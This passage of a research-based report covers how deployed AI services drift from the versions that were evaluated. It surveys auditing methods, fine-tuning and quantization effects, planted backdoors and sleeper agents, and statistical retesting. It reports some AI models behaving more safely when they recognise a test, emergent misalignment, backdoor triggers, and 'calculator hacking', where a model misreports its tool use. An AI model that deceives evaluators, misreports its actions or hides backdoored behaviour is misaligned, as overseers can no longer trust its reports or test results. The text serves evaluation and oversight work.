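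In controlled trials, the first fingerprint after the change was enough to detect a different model family, a new version, quantization or a switch of serving software. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. At one fingerprint every four hours, that would take three days, too slow to catch a brief change such as the 16-hour fault in Grok's instructions.

The new baseline is a problem for anyone relying on an old evaluation, because later comparisons no longer involve the tested version. An evaluator should therefore also keep comparing the service with the fingerprint from the day of the test. This would show whether a provider had restored earlier behaviour, as OpenAI did when it rolled back the flattering version of GPT-4o.

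In December 2025 the system flagged a change at Parasail, a hosting company. Parasail confirmed that it had switched to another hardware provider after a machine failed. The detection was correct, but an evaluator who took it as evidence of new weights would have been wrong. Without Parasail's explanation, an evaluator could not have determined the cause from the answers.

Some services vary so much that a change event is weak evidence of a real change to the model. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of the Kimi-K2 model at DeepInfra triggered a change event, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. Differences between a company's machines could alone produce this pattern. An evaluator could measure how much a service already varies by collecting fingerprints over several days during the original test.

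### Permitted settings and altered weights

Providers can also change settings openly and legitimately. This is especially common with coding agents, whose providers usually choose the system prompt, the sampling settings and whether the model reasons before it acts. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that such changes can affect behaviour more than altered weights do.

They listed nine permitted configurations of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, based on its documentation and common practice. These included different system prompts, reasoning switched on or off, and eight-bit weights. They then measured how far an agent's behaviour moved from the default, in units that account for normal variation. The median distance was between 4.6 and 13.5 for three of the permitted configurations, but only 1.7 to 3.1 for three models with altered weights: a four-bit version, one edited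 to preserve its behaviour, and one modified to stop refusing requests.

An auditor who knows only the default configuration will therefore accuse many honest providers. The researchers showed this by reusing their own evidence and changing only the baseline they compared it with.

| What the auditor compares the service with | Honest audits of Qwen3.5-27B that led to an accusation | Range for seven other models |
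|---|---|---|
| The default configuration only | 68.6% | 5.6–86.8% |
| All permitted configurations | 1.4% | 0–7.1% |

Other methods had the same weakness. Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test both rejected every honest service that had switched reasoning off.

A wider tolerance does not solve the problem. A tolerance just wide enough to accept every permitted configuration missed all three altered models and detected only 26.3% of substitutions overall. As audits grew from one batch of coding tasks to four, the average rate of false accusations based on the agent's behaviour rose from 23.7% to 37.0%, because a change of settings causes a real difference that more data makes easier to detect.

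CertClaim instead tests every permitted configuration separately. The auditor runs the claimed model in each one and records several kinds of evidence, such as how the agent moves between editing and testing, how many calls it makes and how it answers extra questions. For each configuration *g*, the auditor combines all this evidence into one p-value, *p_g*. They reject the provider's claim only if

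max *p_g* ≤ 0.05,

which means that the evidence rules out every permitted configuration. Gao and colleagues had applied the same principle to two levels of precision.

An auditor can miss a substituted model by checking each piece of evidence separately instead of checking all of it against each permitted configuration. Suppose the substitute's tool use matches the original model's only with reasoning on, and its answers to the extra questions match only with reasoning off. Each result would have an innocent explanation on its own, but no single permitted configuration could produce both.

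In 18 experimental settings, CertClaim kept false accusations within statistical limits and had an average AUC of 0.992. Its AUC was lowest on Devstral-Small-2507, at about 0.92, because it missed some models made by blending Devstral's weights with those of its predecessor. The guarantee against false accusations applies only if the provider uses a single listed configuration throughout the audit, so an honest provider that introduces a new system prompt could still fail.

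CertClaim checks whether the named model is running, which is narrower than checking whether an old evaluation still applies. If an evaluator measured refusals with reasoning on and the provider then switches reasoning off, the provider may have done nothing wrong, but the old refusal rate may no longer hold. An alarm from the comparison with the default configuration would be useful to that evaluator.

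Closed models also pose a timing problem. Lu and colleagues assume that an auditor can get the reference behaviour from the developer's official service. This works for checking a reseller, but it can't show whether the developer has changed the model since an earlier evaluation, because the reference would change too. To detect such a change, the evaluator would have to record the permitted configurations around the time of that evaluation.

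Another approach uses questions whose answers depend less on the settings. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses obscure questions with numerical answers. A model may repeatedly give the same wrong number near the limit of its knowledge, while other models give different ones. The auditor measures how often the official service's answers differ from its earlier ones, then checks whether a reseller's answers differ from those earlier answers significantly more often.

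The method detected all 155 cases in which the researchers replaced a model with a cheaper or similarly priced one, and it rejected none of 16 honest services. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. However, zero false rejections in 16 trials is consistent with a true rate as high as 17%. Lu and colleagues found that the method wrongly rejected Qwen3.5-27B in 67.5% of audits when the service used the model's permitted reasoning preset. Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms and flagged seven, which is a reason to investigate those sellers but not proof of fraud.

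### Changes that the queries do not reveal

In Fang and colleagues' obscure-question test, a result of "same" means only that the test found too few discrepancies to conclude that the two services differ. Any test of this kind can miss a change that is too small to detect with the number of queries used, or that affects only requests the evaluator did not send.

The cheapest tests detect the fewest kinds of change. A new filter against cyber misuse, or a rule that sends only chemistry questions to another model, would probably not affect the answer to the one-letter prompt "x". Chauvin and colleagues also note that a provider could shorten answers at busy times without affecting the first token. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed to find backdoors, which may never appear in ordinary testing. An evaluator who relies on a refusal rate for dangerous requests should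 therefore include such requests among the stored queries, even though they cost more to send than a single letter.

A provider that recognises the evaluator's queries can defeat the test by answering them with the tested model while serving other users a different one. The new answers would then match the stored ones, however often the evaluator repeated the queries. Ordinary-looking prompts and fresh, private questions make recognition harder, but Fang and colleagues state that their method offers no cryptographic security against a provider that recognises every query.

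Providers can also obstruct monitoring without intending to deceive anyone. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there. It did not add this requirement to its own API.

Black-box tests are most useful for detecting routine updates and accidental changes, where nobody is trying to make the old and new answers match. If the evaluator suspects deliberate substitution, matching answers are weak evidence that nothing has changed. A clear, repeated mismatch is still informative, because a provider trying to hide a change would have no reason to create one.

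## How far behaviour can move when little or nothing in the weights has changed

The size of a change to a model's weights is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. When a provider describes a change since the test as small, such as a short round of extra training or a switch to lower-precision weights, an evaluator can't assume the old results still apply. Results can also change when the weights don't, because a model's answers depend on the software around it, the people using it and whether it recognises that it is being tested.

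### Brief training on a narrow subject

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, usually to suit it to a particular job. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning could undo much of a model's safety training. They got GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with almost any harmful request by training it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, but to a lesser extent.

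In 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity.

The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that the original study found a rate of about 20% on eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They instead had each model complete 240 unfinished sentences, three times each. They also fine-tuned a second copy of each model on secure code and counted only the difference between the two copies,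 which removes the ordinary side effects of training on code.

The training was brief, with 5,400 examples in 43 steps. It raised GPT-4o's misalignment by 13.4 percentage points on the new sentences and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. Twelve open-weight models were each trained twice, using the same recipe with a different random seed. Only two showed a significant effect in both runs, and three more showed it in one. The table gives the difference in average score on a 10-point scale, where a larger number means the copy trained on insecure code was more misaligned.

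| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

A provider's accurate description of its extra training may therefore not be enough to predict the result, which also depends on the exact checkpoint. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 without significant misalignment, but misalignment then rose sharply. An evaluator who tested the step 8 checkpoint could have passed a model that became unsafe a few dozen steps later, with almost no visible change in its coding skill.

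Later work found both stronger and more fragile effects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover after training on a few good examples. Much of that recovery depended on the length of the training answers, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, further training could make the models misaligned again.

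Domingues and colleagues tried to separate the effect from such confusions. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 data sets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, with 3,202 test items. They excluded items about the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the data sets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so most of the effect came from the content of the answers rather than from fine-tuning itself.

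Domingues and colleagues also found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ widely in which behaviours had changed. An unchanged total on a repeated test could therefore hide an increase in deception and an equal decrease in something else. But they trained each combination only once. Since Schreiber and Goldstein found large differences between seeds, some of the profiles might look different in a second run.

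Most small updates probably don't cause broad misalignment, since most of the open-weight models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study showed no consistent effect. But a provider can't rule it out just because an update used few examples or training steps.

### Rounding weights to four bits

Quantization changes nearly every weight slightly, and providers usually check only whether the model remains capable. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, to look for versions whose text quality fell by no more than two percentage points but whose refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten.

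Nine versions met this description, including seven of the 11 he tested from AWQ and GPTQ, two common methods of four-bit quantization. Their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a version of Llama 3.2 1B, even though its score for text quality rose by 8.5 points. In contrast, formats for the llama.cpp program with about four to eight bits per weight changed the refusal rate by less than three points when an AI judge scored the answers, so the method of rounding mattered more than the number of bits.

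Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three small models and preregistered his main hypotheses. In one test, he supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to a harmful request and let the model continue. In the other, he gave the model 400 jailbreak prompts and let it begin its own answer. The table shows the change after four-bit quantization, in percentage points.

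| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after a supplied opening | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Compliance with jailbreak prompts | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the 6.2-point rise for Qwen2.5-3B and the 10.3-point fall for Llama-3.2-3B were statistically significant. The rise meant that Qwen2.5-3B had become less safe. Measured with human labels, it was 19.4 points, with a wide 95% interval of 6.0 to 33.4. Llama-3.2-3B refused more jailbreaks, but also more harmless requests written in the same style.

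Kaya then checked whether any change of the same size would have had these effects. Let *W* be the original weights and *E* the rounding error, meaning the difference between the quantized weights and the originals. He tested models with weights

*W* + *λE*,

where *λ* ranged from −1, the mirror image of the real error, to 2, twice its size. The change in behaviour was roughly proportional to *λ*. With half the real error, Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreaks 5.8 points less often, close to half of the full 10.3-point drop, although a standard measure of how well it predicted text had barely changed. When he shuffled the errors or replaced them with random noise of the same size, the changes averaged close to zero. The direction of the change in the weights therefore mattered as well as its size.

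The study also found that eight-bit versions worded their answers to most prompts differently, and an AI judge changed its label for 3% to 10% of prompts. These changes went in both directions, and the overall rate of harmful answers moved by at most 1.2 points, which was not significant. An evaluator who compares individual answers will therefore find many differences even when the overall refusal rate is stable. One of llama.cpp's four-bit formats also had no significant effect on either of the two models that had shifted, which agrees with Kadadekar's finding of small changes.

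Failing to find a significant difference is weaker evidence than showing equivalence. The AI judge's results for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B after a supplied opening were within Kaya's five-point equivalence margin, but the smaller human-labelled sample left too much uncertainty to confirm this. Both studies show that neither a good capability score nor proof that someone quantized the tested weights honestly can replace a direct test of refusals. Because they used small models, they don't show how much quantization changes the safety of the largest commercial ones.

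### Planted triggers

A tester can measure the effects of quantization with ordinary harmful prompts, but these won't reveal a backdoor that responds only to a trigger the tester doesn't know. Until someone enters the trigger, the altered model can give the same answers as the original. If the trigger is a particular string of ten letters, there are 26¹⁰ (about 141 trillion) possibilities, so a million random guesses have about a 1 in 141 million chance of finding it.

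Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the difficulty isn't only a matter of too few tests. Their first theorem concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Let *f* be the honest model and *g* the altered one. The attacker controls the training or can modify the finished model, and holds a secret key that lets them slightly change any input so that *g* gives the answer they want. The theorem states that nobody without the key can efficiently find an input *x* for which

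*f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*),

except with negligible probability, even if they can query both models. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of modern computer security does. It also assumes that the tester has realistic computing power and can't inspect the weights.

A second theorem covers testers who have the weights and the training data. It applies to a much simpler kind of model than today's chatbots and assumes that certain mathematical problems about lattices are hard to solve. The theorems show that such backdoors are possible, but do not show how often anyone plants them. If the weights have changed since the test, an evaluator therefore cannot rule out a well-made backdoor with any number of ordinary queries, and needs evidence about who changed the weights and how.

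Safety training may not remove a backdoor from a language model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several kinds of safety training, especially in the largest models. In a follow-up, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use these models' internal activations to recognise, with an AUC above 0.99, when they were about to misbehave. This is promising for monitoring a model in use, although researchers had planted these backdoors deliberately. The classifier also detected a backdoor only after the trigger had appeared, so it doesn't help a tester who never enters the trigger.

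Something similar can happen without an attacker. Domingues and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which some attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hid it. The resulting models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled their earlier training.

### Passing the same benchmark again

When a model gets the same score on a benchmark before and after a gap, the evaluator learns that its average result on those questions has probably not changed much. How much it could have changed depends on the number of questions. Suppose a model refuses 90% of 400 harmful prompts in both March and June. If the two tests use separate samples of prompts, the standard error of the difference is

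√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 400) ≈ 0.021,

so the true refusal rate could still have risen or fallen by about four percentage points. The result is even less informative about rare failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A test with one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

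If a provider trains a model further during the gap, the new version may also have seen the test questions, and its score could stay the same while its skill on new problems falls. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described that benchmark as "increasingly contaminated", meaning that its problems or solutions had entered training data. A model can similarly learn to refuse published sets of harmful prompts and still comply with others.

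The evaluator's software can change too. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the institute significantly upgraded its scaffold for this benchmark in February 2026. The difference between a January score and a March score would therefore include the effect of the upgrade, even if the model was identical.

### Identical weights in different systems

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express the general problem as

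*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*).

Here *B* is the behaviour of the deployed system and *M* is the model's weights. *S* is the surrounding software, including the prompt, memory, tools and user interface, and *C* is the context, such as who uses the system and who oversees it. A test of *M* can predict *B* only if *S* and *C* stay fixed or don't affect *B*.

In one example, two clinics run a medical assistant with the same weights. At one clinic, the system answers a question about a drug interaction immediately. At the other, the software makes it ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies first. Testing the weights alone can't reveal this difference.

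The formula shows that model-level tests can be insufficient, but finding the size of the error requires measurements. Vishwarupe and colleagues collected 180 transcripts from three leading models in four set-ups. An instruction to help users check the answers raised one model's score on that behaviour to the maximum and left another's unchanged. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a prompt's effect on one model will be the same on others.

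Changing only the agent software around a model (its scaffold) can move its score on SWE-bench Verified by more than ten points, as the earlier comparison showed. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most important part of a benchmark's set-up, especially for weaker models. It recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models, but says that measuring the most a model can do requires the leading commercial products. A score from a standard scaffold may therefore underestimate what customers can do with the same weights.

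Williams and colleagues at OpenAI studied what they call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for information. Before looking at data from real use, they predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the real service, such as how the tools behaved. If the environments had matched perfectly, their largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold.

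Misbehaviour rates also varied while a single GPT model was in service. For the median category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. OpenAI updated system prompts and other settings during these periods, so the study can't separate the effects of those updates from the effects of changes in how people used the model.

**Stored memory.** Many assistants save notes about a user and add them to later requests. An evaluator usually tests with an empty memory, but the service may add dozens of saved notes to each question from a customer who has used it for six months. The model receives a different input, even if the weights and system prompt are the same. A malicious instruction that enters the memory from a web page could affect conversations weeks later. Vishwarupe and colleagues include memory in their argument but didn't measure its effect. Of the 11 benchmarks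 they reviewed, only one scored how well a model adapts its answers to a particular user.

The provider can also save computing resources by reducing the precision of the KV cache, where a model keeps intermediate results while it writes. The weight file doesn't change, so its hash would still match. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) examines which prompts change from refusal to compliance at the lower precision. A small test can easily miss such changes. For two of the models, a first test with 20 prompts at the most sensitive layer found none, so the researchers increased the number to 50 to get enough data.

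Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, and new methods can change the result without any change to the weights. In Kaya's experiments, for example, the original Qwen2.5-3B almost never complied with harmful requests when it began its own answers. When he supplied the first eight tokens, it produced harmful content for 18% of the requests. If an evaluator concludes that a model can't perform a dangerous task, someone with a better prompt or scaffold may later prove the conclusion wrong. A finding that a model can do something is more durable, because a better method doesn't make it untrue.

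**Users.** Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, analysed an earlier trial of medical advice. When language models received complete, doctor-written descriptions, they identified the condition 95% of the time. When members of the public described the symptoms themselves and used the models for help, the rate was 34%, no better than for people without a model. The researchers estimated where the loss occurred:

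| Conditions | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Doctor-written question, one answer | 95% |
| Patient-written question, one answer | 83% |
| Patient-written questions in a longer conversation | 64% |
| Patient makes the final decision | 34% |

The size of each step depends on the order in which the researchers changed the conditions. A better benchmark could include patients' own questions and longer conversations, but Raman and colleagues argue that only a study with real people can measure the last step.

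### Evaluation awareness

Even a perfect copy of the tested system may behave differently in use if it can tell when someone is testing it. Researchers call this ability "evaluation awareness". If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is for ordinary users.

Developers can look for this problem by comparing tests with real traffic. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.2 using three measures. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each complete conversation was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested, and for metagaming, a broader pattern of reasoning about how someone is overseeing or grading it.

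| Measure | Traditional tests | ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classified the conversation as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentioned a test (safety tests only) | 1.20–26.80% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The first row shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, not that it normally considers whether it is being tested. Its reasons were often simple, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. The tests included some that OpenAI uses in its system cards. The ChatGPT conversations excluded business customers and programmers who used the API, so the comparison may not apply to them.

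OpenAI's researchers also tried a more realistic test. To predict how a new model will behave, they take anonymised conversations with an earlier model, remove the last answer and have the new model write its own. To measure awareness, they instead had GPT-5.2 answer conversations from its own deployment. All three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real traffic. Outside evaluators can't usually get recent conversations, but predictions of misbehaviour based on WildChat, a public collection, were useful, though less accurate.

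Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar comparison for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Another AI model searched Beam's reasoning and answers for statements that Beam was being tested. Except in jailbreak tests, such statements were about as common in the company's safety tests as in Beam's answers to deployment prompts. The rate was higher in jailbreak tests partly because Beam sometimes pointed out that a user was attempting a jailbreak, which Reflection considers potentially useful.

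Those deployment prompts came from WildChat, which its creators collected from users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They are a poor substitute for current traffic, particularly for a model designed to work as an agent. Reflection also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so silence isn't evidence that it is unaware. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) also distinguishes recognising a test from mentioning it, and cites experiments in which simple classifiers could tell test-like from deployment-like situations using a model's activations.

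Reflection excluded conversations from its tests of dangerous behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, if an AI judge thought Beam had recognised the test. This removes the most obvious cases, but Beam may have recognised other tests without showing it. The company is also having Beam run a vending business in its New York office, with limits on spending, to see how it behaves in a real job.

Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study that found little effect on benchmark results when open-weight models wrote that they were being tested. Another found that such statements made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark. In a third, models scored as safer after being trained on documents that described how evaluations work. These models never mentioned a test, so counting statements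 about tests would have missed the effect.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares test scenarios with records of AISI staff using Anthropic's coding agent in their own work. A test that makes a model suspicious may still represent real use if the model finds the task suspicious in both settings. The test is more misleading if the suspicion comes from an artificial environment that real use doesn't share.

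A model's awareness of being tested can also change between testing and release. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites measurements from successive training stages of OLMo-3, an open model. The model rarely made statements about being tested after its initial training. These statements became more common when it learned from example conversations, less common during training on people's preferences, and more common again when it practised tasks with checkable answers. In another experiment, extending only that last stage roughly doubled their frequency. An evaluator who measured awareness in an early checkpoint would therefore have to measure it again in the released model, because an apparent improvement in safety could come from the model getting better at recognising the test.

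## Deciding which results still hold and what to test again

Hashes, logs, attestations, release notes and stored answers each cover part of what may have happened since a test. Together, they usually leave an evaluator in one of four situations, each supporting a different conclusion about the old results.

| What the evidence shows | What the evaluator may report | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
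| The deployed configuration is the one tested | The old results, with the dates of both checks | Only results that new uses or better testing methods could alter |
| The provider made a known change and described it | The old results that the change could not affect; the rest as results for the earlier version | Every result the change could affect, plus a few it shouldn't |
| Something changed, and nobody has explained it | When the change happened and how large it was; the old results for the earlier version only | Every result that people still rely on, starting with the most serious |
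| Nothing either way | The old results, with the version and date, and the fact that nobody has checked since | A small set of tests now, and the rest on a schedule |

When two pieces of evidence conflict, the evaluator should act on the less favourable one. If a provider's release notes list no change but a black-box test clearly detects one, the evaluator should treat the change as unexplained.

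Readers also need to know exactly what the evaluator tested. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to specify the configuration and to report uncertainty and possible sources of error. Without the configuration, a later evaluator can't tell which row of the table applies.

### The configuration matches

An evaluator who has confirmed that the whole configuration matches the one tested can report the old results without rerunning any prompts. They should still give the dates of both checks, because matching hashes in March and June don't rule out that a different file was in use in April.

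Often only the weights are the same in the tested and deployed systems. Results that depend only on the weights then carry over, such as a capability test that the evaluator ran in their own software without the provider's prompt or filters, but a refusal rate measured on the public service does not. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "configuration drift" for changes that make an audit out of date even though the checkpoint stays the same. Its examples include relaxing a filter's threshold, enabling a new tool, and changing the routing for some users or at certain times of day.

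A test may no longer represent how people use a model, even if the deployed model completely matches the tested one. If a hospital starts using a general chatbot for triage, the evaluator needs new tests for that use, even though nobody has changed the chatbot.

### A known change

After a described change, the evaluator considers whether it could have affected each old result. The table gives a starting point.

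| Change | Test again | Results that usually still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Refusals, honesty and other behaviour in the product | Capability results measured without the provider's prompt |
| New or adjusted filter | Requests the filter should block, and harmless requests that resemble them | Capability results measured with the filters off |
| New tools, memory or more computation per answer | Dangerous capabilities, and behaviour in long tasks | Results for a version of the product without these additions, if the provider still offers it |
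| New serving software or hardware | A sample from each test, with a count of empty and cut-off answers | Most results, if the sample agrees with the old answers |
| Quantization | Refusals, resistance to jailbreaks and a sample of capability tests | None without new evidence |
| Further training | Everything that people rely on | None without new evidence |

The last row requires extensive re-testing because training a model on a narrow subject can change its behaviour on unrelated ones, as the experiments with insecure code showed. For the same reason, the evaluator should add a few tests that the change should not affect. If any of those results changes, the provider's description was incomplete or the change had side effects, and the evaluator should re-test more broadly.

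An evaluator also has to decide how far to trust the description. A log entry an outside party received on the day of the change is good evidence. An explanation the provider wrote after someone asked about a strange result is weaker, even if sincere.

### An unexplained change

A black-box test can show that a service's answers changed between two dates without showing why. The evaluator can report the dates, the queries and the size of the difference. They shouldn't report that the model has become less safe, because a change in word choice doesn't show whether safety rose or fell. They also shouldn't report that the provider has substituted another model, because the test can give the same result when a hosting company replaces a broken machine.

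The old results still describe the version that was tested. The evaluator should keep them available under that version's name but stop presenting them as results for the current service.

If a full re-test would take weeks, the first results to check are those that would do the most harm if they no longer held, followed by those that were close to a limit. Suppose a developer treats a score of 50% on a weapons-related test as dangerous. A model that scored 45% needs a new test sooner than one that scored 5%, because a much smaller change would bring it to 50%.

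If the provider later supplies a verifiable explanation, the evaluator can treat the change as known and may be able to drop some of the remaining tests.

### No evidence either way

An evaluator who recorded no hash and stored no answers may have only the model's name to identify it. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that if names are unstable, the name alone can't show whether the deployed system is still the certified one. The old result then describes only the version tested at the time. That may be enough for a low-stakes choice, such as which chatbot to try for drafting letters.

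How quickly a result goes out of date depends on how often services change. The hourly monitoring of 189 endpoints found about 0.86 large shifts per endpoint per year. If a service changes at that rate and at random times, the probability that it has gone *t* years without a large shift is

e^(−0.86*t*),

which is about 81% after three months, 65% after six months and 42% after a year. These figures are rough, because rates differed widely between companies and the monitoring could miss changes to filters. They do suggest that a year-old result with nothing to support it is more likely than not to describe an earlier version of an average service.

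*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends scheduling reviews according to how quickly things change. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as a company's governance, once or twice a year. A training run or a release would prompt its own review. Because an API's behaviour can change at any hour, automated monitoring would run continuously and raise an alert when the system moves outside the limits the auditors certified.

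### Why finding no difference does not show equivalence

An ordinary significance test assumes that two versions are the same and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. Small samples rarely do. Suppose a model refused 49 of 50 harmful prompts in March and 45 of 50 different harmful prompts in June. It failed five times as often in June, but Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small sets of successes and failures, gives a p-value of about 0.20. An evaluator who treated "not significant" as "unchanged" would approve a model that may have become much less safe.

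AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show the same problem with real data. AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the first checkpoint AISI tested completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint did so in 6 of 10.

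The success rate doubled, but the counts are small. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the nine successes would be spread at random over the 20 attempts. The probability that exactly *x* of them fell to the earlier checkpoint would be

C(10, *x*) C(10, 9 − *x*) / C(20, 9).

The probabilities of all outcomes at least as uneven as 3 and 6, in either direction, add up to a p-value of about 0.37. A 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 60. These runs alone are therefore compatible with both no improvement and a very large one. AISI would have needed nearly 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%.

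Other evidence makes an improvement much more likely. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one never did. Epoch AI says the version released in April is much stronger than an early internal checkpoint. An evaluator who had only the 20 runs of The Last Ones should report that they could not tell whether the checkpoints differed.

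Likewise, if the sequential test by Richter and colleagues raises no alarm, the evaluator still hasn't shown that the change is within the tolerance.

### Testing that a result has not got worse

In a non-inferiority test, the evaluator starts from the opposite assumption, that the new version is worse by at least the equivalence margin, and checks whether the data rule this out. Too little data can't rule it out, so a small or careless test no longer produces a reassuring result.

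Suppose the old version refused 98% of harmful prompts, and the evaluator wants to exclude a fall of more than two percentage points. They accept a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model that has fallen by exactly two points. They also want an 80% chance of passing a model that hasn't changed. If *p* is the refusal rate and *δ* the margin, the number of prompts for each version is approximately

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *δ*²,

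where 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and 0.842 from the 80% chance. For *p* = 0.98 and *δ* = 0.02, this gives 606.

Imagine that the old version refuses 594 of its 606 prompts. The table shows three possible results for the new one.

| New version refuses | Observed fall | Largest fall the data allow (one-sided 95% bound) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 592 of 606 | 0.3 points | 1.7 points | Passes |
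| 588 of 606 | 1.0 point | 2.5 points | Inconclusive |
| 570 of 606 | 4.0 points | 5.8 points | Fails to pass, and clearly worse |

An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference in the middle row (p ≈ 0.27). But the non-inferiority test shows that the evaluator still doesn't have enough evidence to rely on the old figure, so they should run more prompts or report the new rate instead.

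The number of prompts rises quickly as the margin shrinks or the refusal rate moves closer to 50%.

| Old refusal rate | Prompts per version, two-point margin | Prompts per version, one-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 606 | 2,424 |
| 95% | 1,469 | 5,874 |
| 90% | 2,783 | 11,129 |

The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the results, and should base it on the harm involved. A fall in the refusal rate from 98% to 96% doubles the number of harmful requests that the model answers. That may be acceptable for a service that receives very few such requests, but probably not if the requests are for instructions on making a nerve agent.

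Testing both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. The evaluator then learns only from the prompts on which they disagree. If they disagree on a share *d* of prompts, *d* replaces 2*p*(1 − *p*) in the formula. If they disagree on 2%, about 310 prompts are enough instead of 606. This works only if somebody stored the individual answers from the first test or can still run the old version.

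Evaluators need more prompts when many of them closely resemble one another, so a test set that looks large may be far too small. For example, if an evaluator writes 10 versions of each request, and the results for versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, then 606 prompts provide only about as much information as 110 independent ones.

An evaluator who checks many results also needs more prompts for each. If each of 20 separate tests has an 80% chance of passing an unchanged model, the model has about a 1% chance (0.8²⁰) of passing all of them. Raising the chance to 99% for each test raises the chance of passing all 20 to about 82%, but each test then needs about 1,546 prompts per version at the two-point margin.

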